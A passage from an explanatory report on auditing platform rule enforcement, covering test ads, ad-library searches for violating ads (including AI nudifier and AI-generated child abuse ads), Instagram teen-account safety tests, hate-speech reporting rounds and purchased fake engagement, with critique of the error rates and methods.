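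YouTube has the best case for this reply, because approval was evidently not the last step in the 2024 American test. It approved four ads, then asked the testers for more identification before it would run any of them, and paused the account when they didn't provide it. Nobody knows whether the ads would have run if the testers had identified themselves, and a determined propagandist might have been able to provide the identification. A careful auditor would say that a platform "approved" an ad rather than that the ad "would have run", since the evidence shows only the approval.

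Companies also say that they check ads again after publication. Auditors can't test that if they always withdraw their ads before publication, but they can publish ads that break the rules without harming anyone. In November 2024, Global Witness submitted an ad to TikTok, in English and in Irish, that gave the correct date of the Irish election. The ad would have misled nobody, but it broke TikTok's ban on political advertising, and TikTok approved it. The three shoddy ads that Global Witness published on X in South Africa provided a similar test, although the group had meant them for another purpose. They broke X's quality rules and ran for 24 hours, until the group took them down.

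Outsiders can also see some of the later enforcement against accounts. By the time the midterm auditors published their results, Facebook had suspended one of their three dummy accounts, but only after they had deleted that account's ads. In the German case, Meta said its systems had disabled Ekō's advertising page before the company knew about the research. If so, a later check worked, but outsiders can't verify the timing.

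Ads that really ran give better evidence than test ads. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads since February 2026 for services that use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, so its later checks do catch a lot, but they came too late for many people because the ads reached millions of users.

Meta's other standard objection is that the samples are small. After the midterm test, it called the samples "very small" and "not representative" of the political ads it reviews every day. After the Irish test, it added that Global Witness had misunderstood how its systems work, according to the Irish Examiner's *Hateful ‘burn all gays’ ads approved for publication*. The objection about sample size is reasonable for any one test, but it is less persuasive against the first tests in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya,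 Norway and Brazil together, in which Facebook ended up approving all 62 ads.

The Indian test, like the midterm one, was smaller than it looks. Access Now and Global Witness' *Votes will not be counted* (2024) describes 48 ads, but these were 16 ads, each in three languages, as The Wire explains.

Meta is right that these tests don't measure how it handles ordinary ads. But Meta has the records to calculate a better figure, and Foxglove complains that the company refuses to say how much hate speech reached Facebook during the Kenyan election.

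TikTok's replies have been more informative. It said that its software had correctly flagged the South African ads and that a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. RTÉ reported that TikTok gave the same explanation six months later for all 16 Irish ads. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation. If it is true, the moderators needed clearer instructions or more time, and better detection software would not have helped. TikTok also called such errors "the exception", which is hard to reconcile with its approval of all 40 test ads.

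### Sending permitted ads as well

Auditors can't use withdrawn test ads to measure harm or to estimate how common forbidden ads are among the ads real advertisers buy. They also can't use them to find wrongly blocked ads unless they submit permitted ads too.

The study of political ad rules by Matias and colleagues is a useful model for writing test ads. The researchers wanted harmless ads that a careless reviewer might mistake for political ones, so they used public data to create them. Some advertised albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate in the 2018 midterms. Others invited people to a national park or a Veterans Day parade. Seven volunteers posted the ads, some from the United States and some from abroad, paying in foreign currency. Each ad was scheduled to run for 48 hours on a budget of one dollar or pound a day. Facebook allowed 99% of the album ads but only 89%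 of those for parks and parades.

The team took two precautions that other auditors could copy. It registered its analysis publicly before collecting any data, so it could not choose a method afterwards to suit the results. It also appealed against two of Facebook's ten rejections, and Facebook reversed both, which supports the researchers' view that the ads were permissible. They did not test whether forbidden political ads got through, partly because US law bars non-profit universities like theirs from campaigning for candidates.

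Ekō's German result would have been easier to interpret if Ekō had also sent Meta, for comparison, a polite ad about immigration from the same kind of account. If Meta had rejected that too as a possible political ad, its five rejections of the hateful ads would be almost no evidence of whether it can recognise hate speech.

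## Searching ad libraries for violations

An auditor can find forbidden ads that real advertisers got past review by searching an ad library, a public archive of ads that a platform has run. The auditor doesn't have to write and submit test ads, and the company can't reply that the forbidden ads never went live.

### What a library records and leaves out

Meta's Ad Library covers Facebook, Instagram and its other advertising services. Each entry shows the ad's text, pictures or video, the link, the page that ran it, the dates and an ID number. Entries for political ads also show who the advertiser says paid, and rough ranges for spending and views. Meta keeps political ads for seven years. Other ads once disappeared from the library as soon as they stopped running, and still do in most countries outside Europe.

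Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep every ad they show, political or not, in an archive until a year after it last appeared. Meta has archived all ads shown in the EU since 17 August 2023, along with information on whom they targeted and reached, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal paper on the law's effect on advertising.

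An ad that Meta rejects in its first review never runs, so it never enters the library. The only violating ads in the library are those that the first review missed, including some that Meta caught later. The DSA creates another gap, because when a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the library must replace the ad's content and the name of whoever paid for it with the reason for the removal. An auditor who searches after the removal can read the reason but can't check it against the ad.

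### From a search term to a coded set of ads

The auditor starts with search terms, such as phrases that forbidden ads tend to use, or the names of advertisers and websites that have broken the rule before. Each ad can lead to others, because one page often runs many ads and several pages may link to the same website. The auditor saves each ad with its ID and the date, then has two raters judge it against the saved policy text. Advertisers often run the same picture and text many times, so the auditor has to decide whether to count repeats separately. Checking the same IDs a few weeks later shows which ads the platform has removed.

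Searching an ad library by keyword misses advertisers who avoid the obvious words, and searching it for known offenders misses new ones. Both methods give a minimum count of violations, without the total needed to calculate a rate.

Collecting every ad from a defined group of advertisers takes far more work, but it gives researchers at least one total from which to calculate a rate. Le Pochat and colleagues did this in their study of Facebook's political ads.

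### Every ad from 215,030 advertisers

Facebook regularly publishes a list of pages that have run at least one political ad. The researchers followed all the pages on these lists between April 2020 and January 2021, in 71 countries, and found ads from 215,030 of them. Their software visited each page's entry in the library about once a day and copied whatever ads were running. Fourteen days after an ad first appeared, the software checked whether Facebook had since labelled it political.

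Facebook also offered an official tool for automated searches, but it returned only ads already marked as political. A study that relied on it would have left out every political ad that Facebook missed.

By February 2021 the researchers had collected 33.8 million ads, of which advertisers or Facebook had labelled 4.2 million as political. To find political ads that neither had labelled, the researchers needed only a list of political actors, because Facebook's policy treats every ad from a politician, party or similar body as political, whatever it says. Judging each ad by its content would have been slow and open to dispute, because Facebook's definition also includes ads on social issues that "seek to influence public opinion".

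The researchers compiled a list of 102,617 political Facebook pages from American and Brazilian election records, curated lists, and the categories that pages choose for themselves, such as "Politician". One author checked a random sample of 50 American pages that had chosen a political category, and all 50 were correctly categorised. If a page on the list ran an ad without declaring it as political, and Facebook didn't catch it within 14 days, the researchers counted the ad as missed.

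Some of these ads don't look very political. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from Elizabeth Warren's page offering 20% off in her campaign shop. Facebook's rule still covers it. Because the researchers applied the rule as written, they didn't have to decide for themselves what counts as a political ad.

The researchers had no such shortcut for finding ads that Facebook had wrongly flagged as political, so three of them read 300 ads that Facebook had flagged in the United States and 300 that advertisers had declared political themselves. Of the 300 flagged ads, they judged 166 not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. The wrongly flagged ads included one for a Las Vegas car dealer and one for a news app that promised a recipe for peanut butter pie.

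### Working out the error rates

Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads as political in total. If 55.3% of them were not political, as in the American sample, Facebook was wrong about 40,191 and right about 32,487. Adding the 116,963 political ads it missed gives 189,641 decisions.

| Decision | Ads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Political, and Facebook caught it | 32,487 | 17% |
| Not political, but Facebook flagged it | 40,191 | 21% |
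| Political, and Facebook missed it | 116,963 | 62% |

The last two rows are the wrong decisions, which make up 83% of the total. Of the 72,678 flagged ads, 32,487 were political, so precision is 45%. Those 32,487 were among 149,450 political ads, so recall is 22%.

The precision figure favors Facebook because it counts the 69 disputed ads as correct. Counting only the 65 ads that the raters agreed were political lowers precision to 22%. The calculation also applies an American error rate to the whole world, and the sample of 300 has a margin of error of almost six percentage points.

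The recall figure has a different problem, because it compares ads Facebook caught on all kinds of pages with ads it missed on political pages only. On political pages alone, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%. That is a poor result for pages that should have been the easiest to check, since many of their owners had described them as political.

However, the 4.9% figure measures only what Facebook caught after an ad started running. Facebook said that before the 2020 election it rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the United States because the advertisers had not completed its identity checks. An advertiser can submit the same ad several times, so the 3.3 million isn't comparable with the other numbers, but Facebook's review before ads ran probably caught far more than its later checks did.

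The researchers' software also missed about a million political ads that the official tool later listed. Some had started and stopped between daily visits, and others belonged to very large advertisers, for which the library would not load more than 7,800 ads at a time.

### Why the United States looked better

To compare countries, Le Pochat and colleagues changed the denominator to all ads from political pages, including those the advertisers had declared. Facebook missed 4.5% of these ads worldwide. It missed less than 1% in the United States but 45% in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*.

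The researchers suggest that Facebook's software may have worked less well in some languages or failed to recognise what counts as political locally, but they say other differences, such as election timing, prevent a firm conclusion. Their own counts point to another explanation, because Facebook was no better at catching undeclared ads in the United States than elsewhere once the ads were running. American political pages failed to declare 11,356 ads, and Facebook caught 416 of them, or 3.7%. In the rest of the world, it caught 5,594 of 111,617, or 5%.

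The American rate was low mainly because advertisers there declared about 99% of their ads, compared with roughly 92% elsewhere. Facebook may deserve some of the credit, since advertisers would learn to declare their ads if its first review were strict. The library doesn't include the ads Facebook rejected at that stage, so it can't be used to check this.

### Ads that ran during the ban

Facebook banned political ads in the United States from the day after the November 2020 election until March 2021, with a temporary exception for Georgia. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. They inferred from each page's history that these ads were very likely political, but they did not read every ad, so some of the pages may have switched to ads that the ban allowed.

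Of the 75 pages worldwide with the most ads caught by Facebook, five had declared nearly all their ads before the election and stopped declaring them afterwards, while still selling political T-shirts or campaigning on civil rights and the environment. Facebook took down only 3% of the ads those five pages ran after the election. All 75 pages could keep advertising after Facebook caught them, and only 22 began to declare more of their ads.

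Facebook often labelled undeclared ads too late to make much difference to the public. By the time it labelled them, about 55,000 had already run for more than a week or finished their planned run. When WXPR (2021) asked whether Facebook had improved since 2016, Laura Edelson, who co-wrote the study, said it had "gotten somewhat better". Most political advertisers followed the rule on declaring their ads, and the share of political ads that Facebook had to catch after launch was 1.7%, down from 9.7% in an earlier study covering 2018 and 2019.

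Nobody could repeat this study today from the library alone. Ads that Facebook caught stayed in the library for seven years, but ads it missed disappeared once they stopped running, so a later search would find few of them. Auditors therefore have to collect ads while they are running, at least in countries where the platform doesn't archive every ad.

### Ads for apps that make fake nudes

In June 2025, Meta announced that it was building technology to detect ads for apps that make fake nude images of real people. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has since run audits to check the results. In September 2026, it counted 11,336 such ads, including 1,616 on which Meta had taken no action.

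At least 5,909 of the ads, or 52%, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported on and named to Meta. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. That may be true of the other ads, but it is a weak explanation for these, because recognising a known website or advertiser is much easier than judging a new image. The 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of such ads that come from repeat offenders, because auditors who already have a list of names will find ads from those names most easily.

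### Ads containing child abuse imagery

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found a more serious failure in the same library. In August 2026, Wired reported on 53 ads that the group had identified as containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Meta said most of them had run before it introduced new AI tools to detect harmful ads (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Caught Running Hundreds Of Ads Featuring AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images*). The group tested this explanation by looking for newer ads and found more than 250 that had run since the beginning of August.

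The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) counted 332 such ads in total for the year. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reported that they reached more than 29,000 people. The true reach was probably higher, because Meta's ad library publishes this figure only for some regions.

By 1 September, Meta had removed 183 of the 332 ads, or 55%. The group sent Meta its findings the next day, and within hours Meta removed the other 149. In the following days, the group found dozens more similar ads.

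Meta's spokespeople said that most of the ads had fewer than 200 views, that advertisers had spent less than $5,000 on them in total, and that some were hard to detect because children appeared only briefly or were blurred. The low figures suggest that relatively few people saw the ads, but that does little to lessen the harm to the real children whose photographs some advertisers used. It also doesn't explain how the ads passed a review that Meta says covers every ad.

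The difficulty of detection excuses Meta's first review of the ads more than its response to reports about them. The group used Meta's reporting form to flag 129 of the ads while they were running. Meta took at least a week to answer. It replied that 73 of the ads did not break its standards and that it had already removed the other 56. It sometimes removed one ad and approved an identical copy.

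The group also found that the library's removal notices were unreliable. For 113 of the ads, the notices cited rules on adult content or gave a general reason, without mentioning children. Meta corrected them after the group pointed this out. A count of child abuse ads based on the original notices would have missed 113 of the 183 that Meta had removed by then, or 62%.

Outsiders can also use the library to check a company's public statements. Meta told an Australian trade publication that the first 53 ads "were not targeted towards Australian users". The group looked up the targeting information in Meta's library and found that dozens of the ads were.

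### Handling illegal material

An auditor normally saves a copy of every ad, but American law makes it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI produced it. The Tech Transparency Project reported all the ads it found to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. Other auditors who find ads containing such material should report them to a similar body and not copy or share them.

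People can use an ad's ID number in the library to discuss it without circulating the image. Warner (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta about the first batch. He asked when the company had identified and removed each ad, and told it to answer with ID numbers, without the content. He also objected that Meta's library offered no way to report ads that had stopped running, although the public could still view them there.

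These restrictions make it hard for other researchers to verify the findings. The best available check came from San Francisco's city attorney, whose office independently reviewed many of the ads, according to *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026).

### How complete the archives are

Every audit of this kind assumes the platform's ad library is complete. Le Pochat and colleagues had no reason to think Facebook was omitting ads, but they could not rule it out. Auditors can partly check for omissions by asking volunteers to record the ads they see and then looking for those ads in the library.

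Before the EU elections of June 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, commissioned the research company CheckFirst to test the ad archives of 11 large technology companies. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* explains that the test covered how well each archive worked under realistic demands and how easy it was to use. CheckFirst concluded that no platform offered fully adequate tools and that each presented its data in a different format, making comparison difficult. Mozilla's announcement of the results, *X’s transparency tools ‘an utter disappointment’*, also reported missing data and bugs.

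Even a complete ad archive may not identify the advertisers. The DSA requires platforms to show who paid for an ad and on whose behalf it ran. In an earlier audit of 4,215 ads for apps that make fake nudes, Indicator found that Meta had accepted payer names such as "ddd" and "111". The Tech Transparency Project found blank or meaningless entries on most of the child abuse ads shown in the EU. Indicator found more accurate names on ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan, so Meta can evidently collect better information. The Tech Transparency Project used accurate names to trace several of the child abuse ads to three of Meta's authorised resellers in China.

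On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for its poor ad archive, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). According to PPC Land, the archive was excessively slow and lacked the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that paid for them. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its barriers to researchers.

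The process was slow. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in summer 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). After the decision, X had another 90 working days to repair the archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. That put the deadline in spring 2026, about two years after Mozilla published its complaints.

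## Running test accounts and reporting violations

Many of a platform's promises concern things other than ads, such as whether an adult can message a child or how quickly the company deals with a reported post. Auditors usually need their own accounts to test these promises. Opening fake accounts generally breaks a platform's terms and can carry legal risk, but it lets an outsider see roughly what a 13-year-old user would see.

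### Testing Instagram's safety tools

In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, a set of default restrictions for teenagers on Instagram, and promised parents "peace of mind". In March 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director who had worked on user protection, began testing whether Instagram's safety tools worked. He then recruited Cybersecurity for Democracy, the research team behind the midterm ad test, and campaign groups in the United States and Britain. Their joint study, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, covers nearly every safety tool Meta advertised for teenagers on Instagram.

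The testers started from Meta's own list of 53 tools. The list consisted of press releases, some of which described features that Meta had since withdrawn. The testers left out four entries that were not mainly about safety and two that they could have tested only by uploading harmful content, which left 47.

The testers set up three kinds of account. The first was a teenager's account, which kept every default setting and which they used immediately and again two weeks later. Auditors can also use this kind of account on chatbots. The second was a parent's account that supervised the teenager's. The third kind was hostile accounts belonging to invented adults and other teenagers, only some of whom followed the teenager. For each tool, the testers wrote a scenario that specified which accounts to use, when the tool should activate and what it should do, then ran it on an iPhone and recorded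 the screen.

Some of the scenarios were very simple. In 2019, Meta announced that Instagram would warn people who were about to post a hurtful comment, and gave "you are so ugly and stupid" as an example. That made the comment an especially fair test, but when the testers posted it, no warning appeared.

A tool was rated red if Meta had removed it, or if a user could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. It was rated yellow if it worked as described but had a limitation, such as being off by default or reducing harm without preventing it. It was rated green only if it worked, was on by default, prevented harm and made the platform safer for other users too.

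| Area | Tools tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Fairplay emphasises that only eight tools, or 17%, worked as advertised without limitations. For an enforcement audit, which checks only whether Meta did what it said it would, the better figure is 17 tools, or 36%, because by the study's definition the yellow tools also did what Meta had described. Making teenagers switch on a safety tool themselves may be bad design, but it breaks no promise unless Meta said the tool was automatic.

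Several entries on Meta's list overlap, so the 30 red ratings don't represent 30 separate failures either. In March, an adult could start a private chat with a teenager who didn't follow them by replying to the teenager's Instagram Story. That bug contradicted two announcements, from 2021 and 2024. The testers also appear to have given a red rating to a tool for resetting recommendations, although they wrote in their notes that they never tested the reset. They had instead tried a "not interested" button, which had little or no lasting effect. These problems affect the percentages more than the main finding, because some of the most important protections Meta had promised were faulty.

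### When a tool does not appear

Cybersecurity for Democracy repeated the tests in June and July 2025 with new accounts. Béjar also took part in this round, so the replication was not fully independent, but it showed which problems had lasted. Meta had fixed the messaging bug by then, but it had not deleted the conversations adults had started through it or warned the teenagers involved. Another tool, which warns users about offensive captions, did not appear in March but worked in July. The testers could still get past it by changing a few letters or using a Spanish insult.

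The caption tool illustrates the main way this kind of test can go wrong. If a safety tool fails to appear, the company may have withdrawn it or released it only to some users, phones or countries. Fairplay reports that nine of the red-rated tools never activated and seemed to have been discontinued. The evidence is stronger for some tools than for others. Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders never appeared, and the option to turn them on was gone from the settings, so Meta had almost certainly removed them. Meta also said that reminders would tell teenagers to close the app late at night, but the testers knew only that none had appeared.

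An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by running the same scenario on several phones in different places. If the tool appears on only some of them, the cause is probably how the company released it. The Instagram testers used the latest version of the app but an old version of iOS, so it would be worth varying the iOS version in a repeat test.

Meta's standard objection to tests with invented teenagers is that they are unrealistic. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal and an academic researcher found that Instagram recommended sexual videos to test accounts registered as teenagers, and Fairplay quotes Meta's response that this was "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram". This is a poor defence of a feature that doesn't work, because a rule that adults can't message teenagers should also stop a tester's message. Fairplay also makes no claim about how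 often teenagers come to harm, which it says would take large surveys to establish.

Readers may reasonably wonder whether the testers wanted Instagram to fail. Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he brought in the campaign groups because he believed only regulation would improve matters. Cybersecurity for Democracy took no part in the sections that call for legislation. Publishing the scenarios is a better safeguard, because anybody who doubts a result can open two accounts and repeat the test.

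In October 2025, Meta announced that it would model Teen Accounts on the PG-13 film rating. Laura Edelson, who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, objected in an interview that Meta had not said how anyone could tell whether the changes worked. She would have preferred that Meta fix its existing tools first.

### Accounts that differ in one trait

The testers' teenage accounts received violent and sexual videos even on Instagram's strictest content setting. This contradicts Meta's promise to make sure that teenagers see content suited to their age. But the testers did not run a comparable adult account, which might have received far worse videos, so the result doesn't show that the setting has no effect.

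To test whether Instagram treats 15-year-olds differently from 25-year-olds, an auditor can open two matched accounts on the same day that differ only in the stated age. Each account has its own phone number and its own phone, and the two phones are the same model and wiped beforehand. The auditor uses both accounts in the same language and city, follows the same people, and scrolls at the same speed for the same number of minutes a day. The auditor saves everything Instagram shows each account. Raters then label the videos without knowing which account received them.

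Keeping everything else equal is difficult because platforms use many signals besides the age on the account, including the device. Instagram's Multi-block feature is meant to stop a blocked person from returning with a new account on the same phone. It didn't work when the testers tried it, but its existence suggests that Meta tries to link accounts that share a device. If the 15-year-old's and 25-year-old's accounts were used on the same phone, Instagram might treat them as one person.

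Location and language can also affect the results. The testers found that Instagram blocked some harmful search terms in English but not in Spanish, so two accounts in different countries could receive different results for reasons unrelated to age. Putting both accounts on one internet connection solves that problem but gives the platform another reason to link them, so separate connections in the same city are safer.

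Testers can easily overlook how an account's own history affects what it is shown. In the summer round, the testers searched for self-harm content to see whether Instagram would block it, and Instagram then began recommending such content elsewhere in the app. That is a serious finding about Instagram, but the later recommendations no longer showed what an account would receive without those searches. Using separate accounts for searches and recommendations would have avoided this problem.

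Even perfectly matched accounts will see different videos, since platforms constantly run experiments and update their rankings. The auditor therefore also needs some pairs of accounts that are identical, including in age. If the videos shown to two identical accounts differ as much as those shown to a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, the test has not detected any effect of age. Without these pairs, an auditor can easily mistake ordinary variation for discrimination or protection.

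It is safer to treat each pair of accounts as a single observation, even if it yields a thousand videos, because each video an account watches influences the next ones. If age made no difference, either account in a pair would be equally likely to be shown more harmful videos, ignoring ties. The chance of the same age group being shown more harmful videos in every pair would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%, with five pairs and about 3.1% with six. An audit therefore needs at least six pairs to meet the usual 5% standard, and with only six, all of them must agree.

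### Scripted users and real ones

Meta's complaint about artificial experiments is more reasonable for tests of recommendations, because the results depend on how the invented user behaves. According to Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation opened an account posing as a 15-year-old girl and found that 97% of the short videos recommended to it were likely to be harmful, particularly in large numbers. Meta said it disagreed with the findings and the "limited methodology" behind them. The Wall Street Journal's test accounts appeared interested in "racy content".

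If a tester lingers on every video about depression, the platform will probably show more of them. It may well do the same to a depressed teenager, so the test is still useful, but a figure like 97% doesn't measure what the average 15-year-old sees. An auditor can show how much the results depend on behaviour by running several accounts with the same user profile. The auditor can scroll past everything at a constant speed on one account, pause on sad videos on another, and also search for them on a third. Harmful videos on the first account are the hardest for a company to dismiss. The Instagram testers had some evidence of this kind, since their new summer accounts received sensitive content in the home feed before the testers had searched for any.

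Another solution is to collect data from real users, who may be paid or volunteer. In 2020 and 2021, Facebook repeatedly said that it had stopped recommending political groups to its users. The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology companies, checked this with a paid national panel of Facebook users who let software send it data from their feeds. By January 2021, it had data from more than 1,900 people. Gizmodo Australia reported that 12 of the 100 groups recommended most often to the panel were political, and that the panel's Trump voters received such recommendations most often.

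The panelists were real users with years of history on the platform, so Facebook could hardly call this an artificial experiment. Input's *Facebook is breaking promises about not recommending political groups to users* reported the company's response that it had a clear policy and was investigating. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) later reported that Facebook's internal investigation had confirmed the problem. Six days after the first article, an employee declared the problem "mitigated", although the company was still looking for the cause. On 10 February, Facebook blamed "technical issues". Outside auditors rarely see internal evidence that supports their findings.

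By then, Mark Zuckerberg had already told investors, on 27 January, that Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) tested this renewed promise between February and June. Just under a third of 2,315 panelists received at least one recommendation for a group that promoted a political organisation or politician. This does not show whether Facebook had improved since January, because the first study reported a share of popular groups and the second a share of people.

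Facebook had not said how it defined a political group. The Markup dealt with this partly by choosing groups that almost anybody would call political, such as "Michigan Republicans". A harder problem was that Facebook had recommended more than three-quarters of the groups to only one panelist each. Those recommendations still broke Facebook's promise, but they are weak evidence of how widely it promoted a particular group. Researchers can check for this problem by removing a few panelists from the data and repeating the calculation. If the result changes a lot, the panel is too small for that question.

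A panel also can't easily show why people received different recommendations. Facebook may have suggested more political groups to Trump voters because of their politics, or because they had already joined more such groups. Matched accounts could separate the two explanations. But the cause doesn't matter for a promise as absolute as Facebook's, and there the panel is more convincing.

### Reporting hate speech

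Companies also promise to act when users report violations. An auditor can test this by finding posts that break a rule, reporting them, and recording how the company responds. Because the posts already exist, the auditor doesn't have to write new hate speech the way Global Witness did for its ads.

The longest-running test of this kind is the European Commission's. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code, agreeing to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove anything illegal. Other companies joined later. For about six weeks in most years, civil society groups and a few public bodies have reported posts they consider illegal under national law. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, explains that these organisations first report each post as ordinary users. If the platform ignores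 the report, they try again through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the platform recognises.

In spring 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 reports. The companies removed 63.6% of the reported posts, down from a peak of 71% in 2020, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). YouTube removed 90.4% and Twitter 45.4%. The next official round ran in November and December 2025, under a revised code that is now part of the DSA system. Overall, the platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content and reviewed 57.7% of the 3,356 reports within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The Commission warns against comparing these figures with earlier ones because the method changed significantly.

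The groups that sent the reports also publish their own figures. The table below comes from the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH, 2026), which coordinated the latest round. The table leaves out data from two organisations.

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a trusted report | Assessed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| Facebook | 60% | 35% | 72% |
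| X | 53% | 53% | 55% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 82% |
| YouTube | 27% | No data | 20% |

YouTube's 20% is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), which concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most reports within 24 hours. INACH's timings depend on whether the platform responded, and YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74% of the reports, though it may have reviewed some of them without telling anyone. An outsider can't distinguish a silent review from no review, so the auditor should describe this measure as a response rate.

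The results for TikTok differ too. Digital Policy Alert gives TikTok's removal rate as 67.7% for ordinary reports and 83.8% for trusted ones, both higher than INACH's figures. Part of the reason may be that only 241 of the 362 reports to TikTok counted as valid. All the platforms except X classified a significant share of reports as disputed or mistaken, and many of the mistakes apparently came from using the wrong reporting channel. Excluding such reports is sensible if the monitors were wrong, but it also raises the removal rate whenever the platform left the posts online. An auditor should therefore publish the rate both with and without them.

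Disagreement about the law can change the measured removal rate considerably. In 2022, Facebook removed 69.1% of the posts that monitors reported and disputed the monitors' judgment on 15.5%. If it left all the disputed posts online, its removal rate for illegal posts was between 69.1%, if it was wrong about all of them, and about 82%, if it was right about all of them. The monitors could narrow this range by having a second expert judge each post before they report it.

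### Trusted reports and ordinary ones

In 2022, the share of posts that platforms removed was 25.4 percentage points higher after trusted reports than after ordinary ones. In INACH's 2025 figures, Meta removed a smaller share after trusted reports. The posts in the two groups differed, so these figures don't show that Meta now pays less attention to experts. In earlier rounds, organisations often used the trusted channel for posts that had stayed up after an ordinary report. If they did the same in 2025, the trusted channel received the harder cases. Randomly assigning each new post to one of the two channels would give a fair comparison.

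A platform can also respond quickly and still leave most of the reported posts online. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess ordinary reports in Slovakia in 2025, which would easily meet the code's 24-hour target. But nearly 80% of the content, which the Slovak group digiQ considered illegal, stayed up. On Facebook, the median wait was 41 days.

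### Whether companies know about the test

Another weakness of the official rounds is that the companies know roughly when they will happen, because the Commission has told them the general period, though not the exact dates. Several of the groups Michalon interviewed said that platforms could also notice the sudden change in reporting patterns. One participant claimed that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the tests. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew, but doubted that this affected how they handled hate speech.

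Some of the groups tested this by running unannounced rounds. Michalon compared these with the official rounds and found that, with few exceptions, platforms removed more content within 24 hours during the official ones. Companies also mostly did worse in a later unannounced round in 2021. From 2023, INACH and 21 other groups monitored five platforms continuously, and most of the platforms fell well short of the code.

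Companies probably try harder when they expect a test, but some of the gap may be due to which countries took part. The unannounced rounds usually involved fewer countries, and results vary widely between countries. In one such project, platforms assessed 98% of the reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania. A round with more Romanian reports would have worse results even if no company had changed its behaviour. The fairest comparison would use the same organisations and countries in both rounds, with a similar mix of posts.

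### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, buys fake likes, comments and followers to test whether platforms enforce their bans on them. Many websites sell them cheaply. The centre has run these experiments repeatedly since 2019, and *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest.

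Between September and November 2025, the researchers opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts, which they kept non-political to avoid influencing public debate. They then bought engagement from ten sellers, who used more than 30,000 fake accounts to deliver it, and later checked how much of it the platforms had removed. Because the researchers had bought the engagement, they knew it was fake, which avoids the disputes that arise over what counts as illegal hate speech.

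| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok, in different places. On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 round. That average gives each platform equal weight, and excluding VKontakte, a Russian network, lowers it to about 43%, which is still a clear improvement.

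VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, so the posts still looked popular. This is a reason to measure the removal of accounts and the removal of engagement separately. Like a test that uses only forbidden ads, this test can't detect false positives, which here would be genuine accounts that a platform deleted by mistake.

Five weeks after the purchases, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of the accounts reported to it. Facebook removed the largest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already removed most of the fake accounts on their own, so the accounts left to report were probably the hardest to recognise. The low figures don't necessarily mean that these two platforms ignore reports more than Facebook does. In the first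 experiment, in 2019, more than 95% of the reported accounts were still active after three weeks, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*.

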